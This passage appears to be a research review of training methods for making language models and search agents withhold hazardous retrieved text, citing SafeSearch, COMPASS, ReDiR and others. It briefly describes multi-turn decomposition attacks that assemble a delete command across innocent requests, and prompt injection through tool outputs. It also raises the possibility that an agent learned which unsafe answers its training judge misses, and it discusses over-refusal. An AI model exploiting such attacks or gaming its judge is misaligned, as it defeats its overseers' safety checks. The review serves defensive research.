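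Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They compared two models whose training differed only in the safety method. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on requests with unclear intent, and about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime, though the researchers think those failures were milder.

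Helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for safe answers to malicious requests, but by much less for other requests. Part of the large gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition. But human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy also preferred the safe-completion model's answers. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found that model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's.

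The evidence is fairly strong for requests typed by users. But the paper doesn't report a test in which a harmless request led to a hazardous page, so it's unclear how well a model trained this way would handle the forum post.

### A reward for search agents

*SafeSearch* applies the same idea to search agents. For a harmful request $x$ and a trajectory $y$, a judge gives a safety label $S(x,y)$, which is 0 or 1, and a helpfulness score $H(x,y)$ from 1 to 4. The objective is to maximise the average of

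$$S(x,y)\,H(x,y),$$

so a bare refusal scores 1, an unsafe answer 0, and a safe answer with concrete alternatives 3.

The reward that Zhan and colleagues used in training is harsher, because an unsafe answer scores −1.5 instead of 0. To see what this changes, suppose the model can either refuse for a certain score of 1 or attempt an answer that will score 3 if it turns out safe, which happens with probability $p$. Under the simple product, the attempt pays off on average when $3p > 1$, or $p > 0.33$. With the penalty, it pays off when

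$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > 1,$$

or $p > 0.56$. That is still a generous allowance for weapon directions. For the model to prefer refusing unless it was 99% sure of being safe, the penalty would have to be about 197.

A smaller term scores the agent's search queries, adding 1 for a safe query and subtracting 3.5 for an unsafe one, with later queries counting slightly less. Zhan and colleagues multiply this term by 0.01, so three unsafe queries lower the total reward by only about 0.09, while the final answer can score from −1.5 to 4.

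The training data combined 12,204 harmful requests with the 79,168 harmless questions from the earlier search training. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with PPO. The last two columns refer to the red-teaming collection.

| Training | Harmful answers, red-teaming collection | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildTeaming | Helpfulness of safe answers | Sessions with a search |
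|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.55 | 72.8% |
| Full SafeSearch reward | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 | 21.8% |
| Without the query term | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.42 | 41.9% |
| Without the helpfulness score | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.81 | 31.9% |
| Without either | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.84 | 15.3% |

The agent trained with the full reward gave 93% to 99% fewer harmful answers than the agent trained only for accuracy, and was also safer than the original model without search. Its accuracy on a trivia test stayed at 54.9%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less. Its harmful answers fell by 72%, 76% and 45% on the three sets, and it still gave harmful answers to almost half of the WildTeaming requests.

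Rewarding safety alone produced an agent about as safe as the full reward did, but its answers were mostly close to bare refusals. The agent trained on the full reward therefore learned to offer more from the helpfulness score. The query term had a surprisingly large effect for its size, perhaps because training applies it at the query itself, which shows the model exactly which step was wrong. All of these figures come from the same judge used in training, an open model called GPT-OSS-20B, so an agent that had learned which unsafe answers the judge misses would look safer than it was.

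The last column matters most for hazardous passages. The trained agent searched in 21.8% of sessions on the red-teaming collection, down from 72.8%, and in only 4.9% on StrongREJECT. Much of its safety may come from not fetching pages, and an agent that fetches few pages gets little practice in leaving hazardous details out of its answers. The search tool also covered only Wikipedia.

Answering a historian's innocent question requires the search, but an agent could repeat the weapon directions alongside a correct answer without lowering its reward. For harmless questions, the reward depends only on whether the extracted short answer is correct, with a small penalty for bad formatting. To cover this case, a developer would have to score the safety of answers to harmless questions too, and include some harmless questions whose search results contain a hazardous passage.

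### Harmless tasks on harmful text

The case for leaving material out is less obvious when a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks for a translation. Chu and colleagues argue that the model should stop. They compare it to a human translator, who must refuse material that could harm the public interest under one international association's professional code. They also mention a man convicted in the United States of supporting al-Qaeda, whose activities included translating the group's books and videos into English. In their view, a model that translates a guide to bullying from English into French helps spread it among French speakers, even though translation is a neutral task.

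Current practice is far from this. Across the nine harmless tasks tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful responses 44.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%, GPT-5.2 35.5% and Llama 3 4.3%. Newer models aren't necessarily safer, since GPT-5.2's rate was higher than that of the older GPT-4 Turbo (21.7%). Rates were higher when the task followed the supplied text more closely, averaging 40.0% for summaries and 7.1% for new posts on the same topic.

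They suggest that missing training data is part of the cause, because they found no example resembling the translation of harmful text in 500 samples from a large public set of human preferences. They recommend training that covers the content as well as the task, and suggest that a model asked to translate could first retrieve the translators' code of conduct and then follow it.

The case against refusing is that some people have to work with such texts. A content moderator may need to know exactly what a threatening post in another language says. A journalist may have to summarise an extremist group's leaked manual, and a historian of propaganda can't study it from polite paraphrases. Refusing blocks people trying to expose or reduce the harm, but does little to hinder someone with bad intentions who already has the text. Chu and colleagues accept part of this argument, cautioning that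 a model trained to refuse could wrongly reject text that only explains a discriminatory term, and that trainers will have to balance usefulness against harm.

Their test doesn't measure that drawback, since every text in it was severely harmful and no user gave a reason for the request. It also provides little evidence about dangerous knowledge. The texts come from ten categories of harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, although their opening example is a translation of nuclear weapon instructions. For many of these categories, the harm comes from the expression itself, and a faithful translation for a moderator does little damage. A translated weapons manual, by contrast, gives working instructions to people who couldn't read them before.

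It may therefore be better to choose each target response based on what it would let someone do than to apply one rule to every harmful document. A moderator removing a weapons manual needs to know what it is and perhaps how serious it is, but not the quantities it lists, so a label or a general summary is enough.

OpenAI's policy for wrongdoing, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, supports the same conclusion. It allows high-level summaries of borderline subjects, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work, but forbids highly actionable support. If the user states an intent to cause harm, the model should decline to give even general information it could give others. Applied to supplied text, the policy would let the model give most users a general summary of the manual, but not a usable translation. This is an inference from a rule about answers in general, and OpenAI may treat such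 tasks separately elsewhere.

### Who writes the target?

Builders also have to decide how to produce the answers. Some use a different model from the one being trained. For example, GPT-4o wrote the answers for Finetune-RAG. Others prompt a model to be careful, then remove that prompt from the training data. Fu and colleagues used this method to have Llama 2 write its refusals, and OpenAI used it to make its SFT targets. A model can also correct its own failures, as in FATE. A stronger model may write better answers, but the model being trained then has to learn an unfamiliar style as well as the safe behavior.

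Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different Wang from the one who trained models on toxic Reddit text) tested how authorship affects preference training in *More is Less*. They took six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that already had some safety fine-tuning. For each model, they built 10,000 preference pairs in several ways and trained with DPO. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests from a public test and counted the answers that GPT-4o gave the worst possible score for harm.

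In the table below, "GPT-4o against own" means GPT-4o wrote every better response and the model being trained wrote every worse one. In the pool method, eleven models wrote responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In the last column, the reward model picked the best and the worst from responses written by the model being trained.

| Model | GPT-4o against own | Pool of eleven models | Original human-labelled pairs | Own responses only |
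|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

Every model was safest after training on its own responses, although all the methods gave similar results on tests of general ability. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the better responses from the worse ones nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, but they couldn't find the exact cue. When the dataset's human-preferred responses replaced GPT-4o's, Llama-2-7B failed on 51% of requests. The failure rate was 49% after matching the lengths of the two responses, 60% after cleaning up the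 formatting, and 53% after matching their relevance.

How the researchers labelled the pairs may explain much of the difference. They automatically marked GPT-4o's response as better, although the other model had already had safety training and must sometimes have given a good refusal. Some pairs may therefore have trained the model to prefer the worse response. Averaged over the six models, the failure rate was 54% with GPT-4o's answers, 22% with the pool and 14% with the model's own responses. About four fifths of the improvement thus appeared once a reward model chose the better response, even though the pool included responses from ten other models. The model's own responses had a smaller advantage over the pool, and with 100 requests per model, chance could account for the gaps in several rows.

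The experiment used harmful requests without documents, but the same main risk applies when documents are present. If a stronger model writes every answer that leaves out the forum post, and the trained model writes every answer that includes it, style alone is enough to identify the better response. Sampling both answers from the trained model after it receives the page would avoid this. If every sample includes the dangerous details, a temporary instruction to leave them out could produce the safe answer. If none do, there is no pair to train on, but the example may still be useful for SFT.

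### Judging each passage before answering

All of these targets require the model to recognise the hazardous passage, and it may fail to do so even when it is able to. When Chu and colleagues asked models to translate 94 hateful texts, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful translation every time. Instructing it to check the text for safety first reduced the rate to 27.7%, and the same instruction brought five other models below 5%. The models also acted in line with their own safety verdicts in more than 93.5% of cases. The test contained no harmless texts, though, so some of the improvement could come from models refusing indiscriminately.

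Checking passages separately also seems better than checking them together. In another test, Chu and colleagues placed each hateful text among three harmless news passages and had a separate safety filter, Llama Guard 3, screen the input before it reached GPT-5.2. The filter stopped every harmful translation when the hateful text stood alone, but 75.5% got through when news passages surrounded the text. When the filter read the same input in chunks of at most 300 words, only 3.2% got through.

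Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, trained models to judge whether each search result was faulty, not whether it was dangerous. They replaced some of the five results for a question with pages that were irrelevant, false, or on topic but unhelpful. Each model learned two separate tasks from such mixtures. In one, it labelled every document as helpful or as having one of the three faults. In the other, it answered the question without writing any labels.

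The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three question sets. The bad documents are an even mixture of the three faults.

| Training | Original results | 40% of documents replaced | All documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 36.8 | 11.4 |
| Labelling, plus answers from the original results | 49.7 | 43.7 | 25.7 |
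| Answers from faulty results only | 42.7 | 39.2 | 29.5 |
| Both tasks | 48.4 | 44.4 | 31.9 |

Practice in labelling improved the answers even though the model wrote no labels when answering. It accounted for most of the improvement when some good documents remained, but practice in answering mattered more when none did. The labelling version was also trained on ordinary question-and-answer data, so some of its gain on the original results may come from that. Keeping the tasks separate also means the model doesn't have to write an evaluation of the documents before each answer. Tu and colleagues count that extra text as a drawback of methods that require it.

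Adapting this to hazardous passages would take two labels, one for whether the text helps answer the question and another for whether it contains something to withhold, preferably applied to each paragraph instead of the whole page. A false or irrelevant document needs only one label because it doesn't help with the question, so the model can ignore it. The forum post may be useful as well as dangerous, and adding "dangerous" to the list of faults wouldn't record that it is useful. The two labels are short, easy to check and free of hazardous detail, so training on them wouldn't teach the model to repeat the directions.

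A builder could also put both steps in a single target, with the labels before the answer. The model could then use its labels when writing the answer, much as it did with the safety-check instruction. But a visible list of dangerous results would show an attacker which page to open, so the labels would have to stay in reasoning that the user doesn't see. Labeling mistakes would also carry over into the answer. If the model wrongly marked a harmless storage guide as dangerous, the historian's answer would leave it out, and with silent omission he would never know.

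## Does the training carry over to unseen sources and tools?

A model may handle the historian's forum post well because it has learned to recognise weapon directions. Or it may have learned only patterns specific to its training data, such as the same few websites, a single search tool and one way of laying out results. The developer can distinguish these explanations with a held-out test, which uses sources, tools or tasks deliberately kept out of training, but not with more examples of the same kind.

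An example can be new in several ways, and a model could cope with some of them and fail on others. In the depot case they might look like this:

- New source: the directions appear in a scanned manual from an online archive, while all the training pages came from forums and encyclopaedias.
- New page format: the same text arrives as a table, or as raw text that has lost its headings.
- New tool: a file reader or a mail program returns the text, or the search tool has a different name and takes different arguments.
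- New task: the historian wants a timeline or a translation instead of an answer to a question.
- New type of hazard: the page explains how to make a poison, while every hazardous training page was about explosives.

None of the datasets described so far comes with a test of all five. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, refusals carried over only partly from one text task to another. LongSafety's large gains on untrained tasks may just reflect a greater tendency to refuse. The more recent evidence comes mainly from agents that face dangers other than hazardous passages.

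### New tasks with familiar tools

Agents often learn to do new tasks without learning to do them safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training methods may not fully solve this, because the relationship between a task and how to do it safely is more complex than the relationship between a task and how to do it without regard to safety. If a small change in the task requires a large change in behaviour, examples of similar tasks are a poor guide to a new one.

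They measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant. For a function $K$ that gives the right behaviour for each task $Q$, it is

$$\text{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|},$$

the largest change in behaviour per unit of change in the task. Earlier work in learning theory links a higher constant to harder generalisation.

Their proof concerns a simple system from control theory. Its state $x_t$, which could be a machine's distance from its intended position, changes according to

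$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the control action and $w_t$ a disturbance. The task $Q$ sets how much each kind of deviation matters, and a fixed matrix $R$ sets the cost of acting. For each task there is an ordinary controller, $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, which does best on average against random disturbances, and a safe one, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, which does best against the worst disturbances of limited total size. The main theorem is

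$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the extreme values of $A$, $B$ and $R$ line up.

With $\alpha = 1$, $\|A\| = 0.1$, $\|B\| = 0.3$ and $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$, the fraction is about 4.2, so the safe controller is at least four times as sensitive to the task. With $\|A\| = 0.2$, $\|B\| = 0.9$ and $\|R^{-1}\| = 2$, it is only 0.59, and the theorem no longer guarantees that safety is harder. Shrinking $\|A\|$ can make the fraction arbitrarily large, but this is partly because a system with a very small $\|A\|$ settles almost at once without help, which leaves the ordinary controller little to do whatever the task is.

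The theorem rests on three assumptions. The system must settle quickly enough on its own. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$, which splits the problem into independent one-dimensional ones. And $A$ and $D$ must both be nonzero in at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$. When Slutzky and colleagues dropped these assumptions in simulations, the safe controller's estimated constant was still consistently higher. The theory doesn't cover avoiding forbidden states, though, and it doesn't directly apply to language models.

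In the experiments, a student model imitated either a safe teacher or an ordinary one, and the researchers measured how far its actions differed from the teacher's. For the linear system and the simulated quadcopter, the table gives the squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action. The last row gives the percentage of a language model's actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

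| Setting | Training tasks, ordinary teacher | Training tasks, safe teacher | New tasks, ordinary teacher | New tasks, safe teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 40.2 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding forbidden regions | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Quadcopter, withstanding outside forces | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Customer-records software | 15.8 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 25.9 |

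Students of the safe teacher did worse on new tasks every time. For the quadcopter, the error was six to eight times as large but still small in absolute terms. This error doesn't measure whether the quadcopter flew into a forbidden region.

The last row is the most relevant to language models. It covers 30 tasks in a program for managing customer records, such as creating an account with a given name and phone number. GPT-5.2 demonstrated each task nine times with seven safety rules in its system message and nine times without them. The rules require warning the user before certain steps, such as saving personal data or entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on seven demonstrations of each of 24 tasks, without showing it the rules. They then tested it on the remaining demonstrations of those tasks and on six new tasks.

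The mismatch with the ordinary teacher rose by about 1 percentage point on new tasks, and the mismatch with the safe teacher rose by more than 9. But a mismatch isn't necessarily a safety failure. A warning in different words counts the same as a missing warning, and so does a wrong click unrelated to safety. Wording alone doesn't seem to cause many extra mismatches, since the two students did about equally well on familiar tasks. On a new form, however, the warning may have to mention fields the student has never had to warn about.

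All 30 tasks also use the same software, so only the task is new. The suspicious values come from the user's instructions, not from anything a tool returned. The model is small and has only 24 tasks to learn unstated rules from. A larger model with more varied examples might infer them better.

### New tools with familiar attacks

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, changed the tools but kept the attacks the same, and got a much more encouraging result. The attacks in their experiments spread a harmful goal over several turns. In one example, no single request looks alarming: a user asks for a function that returns a delete command, then for another that returns the name of the top-level directory, and finally asks the agent to run the two together.

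Their method, ReDiR, leaves the agent's own parameters unchanged and trains an additional component:

1. The researchers split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, run the agent through them, and pause it just before it responds to the last one. They discard sessions in which the harm has already happened.
2. They give the same model the whole task openly, in a single request, and keep a response that safely ends the session.
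3. An encoder, which is the same model with a small set of extra parameters, reads the split-up session and compresses it into eight vectors. Training adjusts the encoder until these vectors, added to the agent's input, make it end the session as it did when the request was open.
4. On harmless sessions, a penalty keeps the agent's behaviour close to the original.

When the agent is running, the encoder rereads the session before every action. The agent can already respond appropriately when the harm is obvious, and the vectors help it do the same when the evidence is scattered.

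Dai and colleagues trained ReDiR on 55 tasks that used file-system tools and tested it on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including a command line, a database, a code repository and an online shop. They also adapted two existing defences, MAGE and ToolShield, using the same 55 tasks. MAGE keeps a separate record of safety-relevant events and checks each action against it. ToolShield tries out tools in advance and records lessons about them. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in the eight new domains.

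| Model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 51.9 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0 | 26.1 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4 | 49.2 | 33.6 | 6.8 |

An attack can also fail because the agent crashes or makes an invalid call, which would make an unreliable agent look safe. Such failures explain little of this result, because agents with ReDiR deliberately ended 85.8% to 98.3% of the sessions before any harm occurred.

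The tools were new, but the attacks came from the same benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, which builds them in the same few ways in every domain. The encoder may have learned to recognise how the attacks are built as well as the harm. Needless refusals in harmless sessions could reveal this. ReDiR caused none in 50 harmless sessions, but only 30 of those used tools outside the training domain, and none came from the five web-based domains. With no refusals in 30 sessions, the true rate of needless refusals could still be nearly 10%. A harder test would include harmless sessions that also assemble a delete command over several turns, for instance to clear temporary files.

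ReDiR did less well against prompt injection, a different type of danger. In AgentDojo, which tests agents with attacks placed in tool outputs, ReDiR lowered the attack success rate from 20.7% to 13.1% for Qwen, from 17.1% to 11.8% for Ministral and from 4.1% to 3.5% for Gemma. These are reductions of 15% to 37%, compared with at least 89% in the new tool domains. MAGE lowered the rate to 1.2% or less, but its agents also completed fewer harmless tasks.

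The target response probably explains much of the difference. ReDiR learned to end a session when the user's own goal is harmful. With a planted instruction, the user's goal is legitimate, so the agent should ignore the instruction and continue. The historian's goal is also legitimate, and he should get an answer even though one of his results is dangerous.

The results also depended on which model wrote the target responses. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on targets written by itself or by one of three other models, then measured how often the agent stopped safely at the last request. With its own targets, the rate was 93.75% on situations used in training and 95.45% on held-out tasks. Targets from the larger Qwen3.5-27B and from DeepSeek-V4-Flash both gave 83.75% on the training situations, but 79.55% and 67.05% respectively on held-out tasks. Testing only on the training situations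 would have missed the difference between these two sets of targets.

### Why both results can be true

These two studies are compatible because they changed different things and measured different outcomes. Slutzky and colleagues tested new tasks in the same software and counted every departure from a teacher's exact actions. Dai and colleagues tested new tools against attacks that worked the same way as before, and counted only successful attacks. An agent that stopped every attack by taking different actions from the teacher's would get a perfect score on Dai and colleagues' measure but could get a poor one on Slutzky and colleagues'.

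The safe action also varied much more in the customer-records tasks than in ReDiR's training. The customer-records agent had to give the right warning at the right moment, which depended on the form and the values entered. In ReDiR's training, the right response to an attack was always to end the session. In the theorem's terms, a function with the same output for every task has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The agent still has to recognise when to stop, but it doesn't have to work out a new safe action for each tool.

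The starting points also differed. The small Llama model had to infer unfamiliar company rules from demonstrations, whereas ReDiR used a judgement that its model could already make when the request was open.

Training on hazardous passages resembles both. Most models can already recognise a request for weapon directions, so the training might mostly teach them to apply that judgement to retrieved text, as ReDiR applies it to scattered requests. But an answer that uses four results and part of a fifth depends on both the question and the page. If Slutzky and colleagues' explanation is right, full refusals should carry over to new tools more easily than answers that leave out one passage, even though the partial answer serves the historian best. Nobody has tested this prediction on search results, and the limited transfer between Fu and colleagues' text tasks shows that a uniform refusal doesn't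 guarantee transfer either.

Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. For search results, separate labels for useful and hazardous paragraphs might do this. Whether a paragraph gives working directions for a weapon depends little on which tool returned it or what the user asked for, so the hazard label might carry over even where a complete answer doesn't.

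### New names and formats

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, changing the domain also changed the tool names, arguments and kinds of output at once. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed these features separately, although with harmless tasks. They built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing by name, phone number or coordinates, and for calculating distances and ticket prices. They then used 6,050 examples to train Qwen2.5-7B to call these tools, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning.

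At test time, Lv and colleagues renamed the tools in three ways and left the descriptions accurate. For example, `calculate_distance_by_coords` became `calculate_the_distance_by_coords`, then `calculate_separation_via_positions`, and finally the meaningless `Tool_a2fb`. With meaningless names, the SFT model made many more invalid calls and its accuracy fell sharply. The model trained by reinforcement learning also got worse, but by less. They conclude that SFT had taught the model to associate names with situations, so it paid too little attention to the descriptions.

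In another test, a familiar tool kept its name but its description now ruled out its old use, and a tool with an unfamiliar name did the job instead. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 29.8 points lower on this test than on ordinary tasks. The gap was 67.7 points after 200 steps of SFT and 50.4 points after 800. Fine-tuning therefore made the model more dependent on tool names. The researchers say that robustness declines as training continues, but on this test the gap was larger at 200 steps than at 800.

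Format changes did little harm to either model's performance, whether the tools returned plain text instead of structured data or one field in the tool call was renamed. These changes were small, however. In the published example, a pair of coordinates follows the words "location is" instead of a field name. A web page with menus, captions and broken tables would differ far more from clean training text. The SFT model did much worse when everything changed together, from finding addresses to registering patients at a hospital.

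To fix this, they altered some of the training sessions, and these altered sessions made up 30% of the data. Some had reworded tool names and descriptions, some had unexpected tool outputs followed by a correction, and some had errors that made the task impossible, followed by a refusal. After 800 steps of training with all three kinds, the gap on the trap test shrank from 50.4 points to 4.1. The model also refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks, compared with 0.2% after ordinary SFT.

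Each kind of alteration mostly fixed the weakness it resembled. With only the reworded tools, the gap on the trap test was 14.9 points, but the model refused just 2.1% of the impossible tasks. With only the impossible tasks, the model refused 99.2% of them, but the gap was still 38.9 points. Similarly, a safety dataset with many tool names may not help with new types of hazard, and one with many types of hazard may not help with new tool names, so the builder would have to vary each feature deliberately.

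Lv and colleagues measured whether the model chose the right tool and got the right answer, so their results bear only indirectly on safety. A model that can't call a renamed search tool never receives the hazardous page, so it leaks nothing, but it hasn't become any better at handling such a page. A renamed tool could also make leaks more likely. If every hazardous page in training came from a tool called `web_search`, the model might learn to withhold hazardous directions only when they come from that tool, and then repeat the same directions when `Tool_a2fb` returns them. Randomizing tool names in some training sessions would be a simple precaution, though its effect on safety is unmeasured.

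### New sources in tests of search agents

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan and colleagues did their safety training with a search tool that covered only Wikipedia, so their results don't show how the trained agents handle forums, shops or leaked manuals. In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also trained search agents to be safe, and they list their reliance on a local retrieval corpus as a limitation. Their main experiments compare training methods, models and amounts of data, but not sources. So neither project shows that the training carries over to unseen websites.

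COMPASS still comes closer to addressing hazardous passages than most agent training, because it corrects individual steps, including those that follow a search. Shen and colleagues start from a harmful request and explore a tree of possible sessions. At each point the agent can write a query, extract information from the results, or answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores the steps by how well they disguise the harmful goal and how likely they are to achieve it. When a session ends in a harmful answer, the researchers select the first risky step, some of the later ones, and the answer. They ask the agent's original model to identify the danger at each point and write a safer alternative. The original and safer versions of each step form a DPO pair with the same history, including the search results.

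A builder could use the same procedure for the historian's question. The risky step would be an extraction that copies the weapon directions, and the safer step would be one that leaves them out.

Shen and colleagues did test whether the training carries over to a different kind of request. Their training data combined 8,000 harmless questions with 2,000 harmful requests, all from WildTeaming, the set of disguised requests. They then tested the agents on new WildTeaming requests and on two collections of mostly plainer ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after training.

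| Requests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming, as in training | 86.8 → 23.2 | 55.2 → 30.3 |
| Red-teaming collection | 37.3 → 14.1 | 16.4 → 7.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 32.3 → 16.6 | 10.2 → 5.8 |

Qwen's harmful answers fell by 73% on the type of request seen in training, and by 62% and 49% on the other two types. Llama's fell by between 43% and 54% on all three. Much of the training's effect evidently carried over to the other types of request. Qwen generated all the training sessions, but they also reduced Llama's harmful answers, though by less on average.

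Some of this safety may come from searching less, as in *SafeSearch*. The trained Qwen agent took 2.58 steps per session on the red-teaming collection, compared with 4.99 before training. All the safety tests in both projects begin with a harmful request, and none tests what either agent would do with the historian's search results.

The comparison in COMPASS also reveals a kind of novelty that is easy to overlook, which is a new evaluation. Zhan and colleagues had used the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B, for their rewards and their tests. Shen and colleagues ran their own comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These are the percentages of harmful answers that each team reports for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent:

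| Requests | Untrained agent, Zhan and colleagues | Untrained agent, Shen and colleagues | SafeSearch agent, Zhan and colleagues | SafeSearch agent, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming collection | 29.1 | 37.3 | 2.2 | 18.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 27.3 | 32.3 | 0.2 | 17.9 |
| WildTeaming | 83.9 | 86.8 | 1.9 | 23.4 |

The two teams' figures differ by 3 to 8 points for the untrained agent and by 16 to 22 points for the agent with SafeSearch training. A stricter judge alone would probably have raised the untrained agent's figures by more than 3 to 8 points. The pattern is consistent with the trained agent having partly learned what its own judge would accept, but differences in prompts, retrieval or training details could also have caused it. Even on the less favourable figures, SafeSearch training removed a large share of the harmful answers.

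### An adequate held-out test

Testing hazardous-passage training would require withholding more than individual pages. Each row of the table lists one thing to withhold from training and the closest test among the studies above.

| What is new | What to keep out of training | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whole websites or publishers, and copies of their text elsewhere | None in *SafeSearch* or *COMPASS* |
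| Page format | A complete format, such as scanned documents | Lv and colleagues, with a small change and harmless content |
| Tool | A tool's name, arguments and style of output | Dai and colleagues, for harm spread over several turns |
| Task | A type of request, such as writing a timeline | Slutzky and colleagues, for customer records; Fu and colleagues, for harmful documents |
| Type of hazard | A whole subject, such as poisons | Dai and colleagues' AgentDojo test, which changes the type of attack |

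A builder should vary the source, the tool and the hazard independently to identify what causes a failure. Suppose there are four families of source, three tools and five types of hazard, or 60 combinations in all. If the builder withholds one source family, one tool and one hazard type, the model trains on 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. Of the remaining 36, 8 are new only in their source, 12 only in their tool and 6 only in their hazard. Another 9 are new in two respects, and one is new in all three. If leaks appear mainly where the source is new, the builder should collect more sources before adding more tools. The experiment should be repeated with other items withheld, in case the first withheld source was unusually easy.

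If poisons are left out of the fine-tuning data, the model's general safety training has probably still covered them. Testing on poisons therefore shows whether the model applies that earlier training to retrieved text, but not whether it can recognise a hazard that was absent from all its training.

Legitimate questions should make up a large part of the test. Each one should appear once with a hazardous page and once with a harmless page of similar length on the same subject. The first version shows whether the model leaks the hazardous passage, and the second shows whether it refuses or drops useful material without cause. The test should also include harmful requests, but the builder should report those results separately, because a model that refuses everything could come out ahead on a combined safety score.

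Beating an untrained model would prove little, because training on safety data without any documents can do that too, as it did for Huang and colleagues. A fair comparison would need a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of prompt-only examples, in which the user asks directly for the hazardous information and no page is present. Both copies should have the same harmless data, the same withheld hazards and about the same number of tokens in their target responses. Total length is a poor basis for matching because the pages are long and the loss mask excludes them. A third copy, trained on sessions in which every page is harmless, would show how much of the benefit comes from practice with tool outputs in general.

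Let $L_P$ be the percentage of answers that leak a hazardous passage after prompt-only training, and $L_T$ the percentage after training on tool outputs. The share of the advantage that survives in new conditions is

$$C = \frac{L_P^{\text{new}} - L_T^{\text{new}}}{L_P^{\text{familiar}} - L_T^{\text{familiar}}}.$$

Suppose the rates are 40% and 5% in familiar conditions, and 42% and 20% in new ones. Then $C = 22/35$, or about 0.63, so nearly two thirds of the advantage carries over. The builder should report the four rates as well, because $C$ becomes meaningless when the advantage in familiar conditions is close to zero.

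Because safety training can make agents search less, part of the test should replay recorded sessions up to the point where the hazardous page arrives, so that every model responds to the same text. In the other part, agents should search freely, which shows how often they would reach such a page in practice.

The judge should be a different model from any that supplied rewards or filtered the training data, and people should check a sample of its decisions. The test needs about 200 cases for each model in each condition to reliably distinguish a leak rate of 10% from one of 20%. It needs more if many of the cases come from the same website, because a model that mishandles one page from a site will probably mishandle the others.
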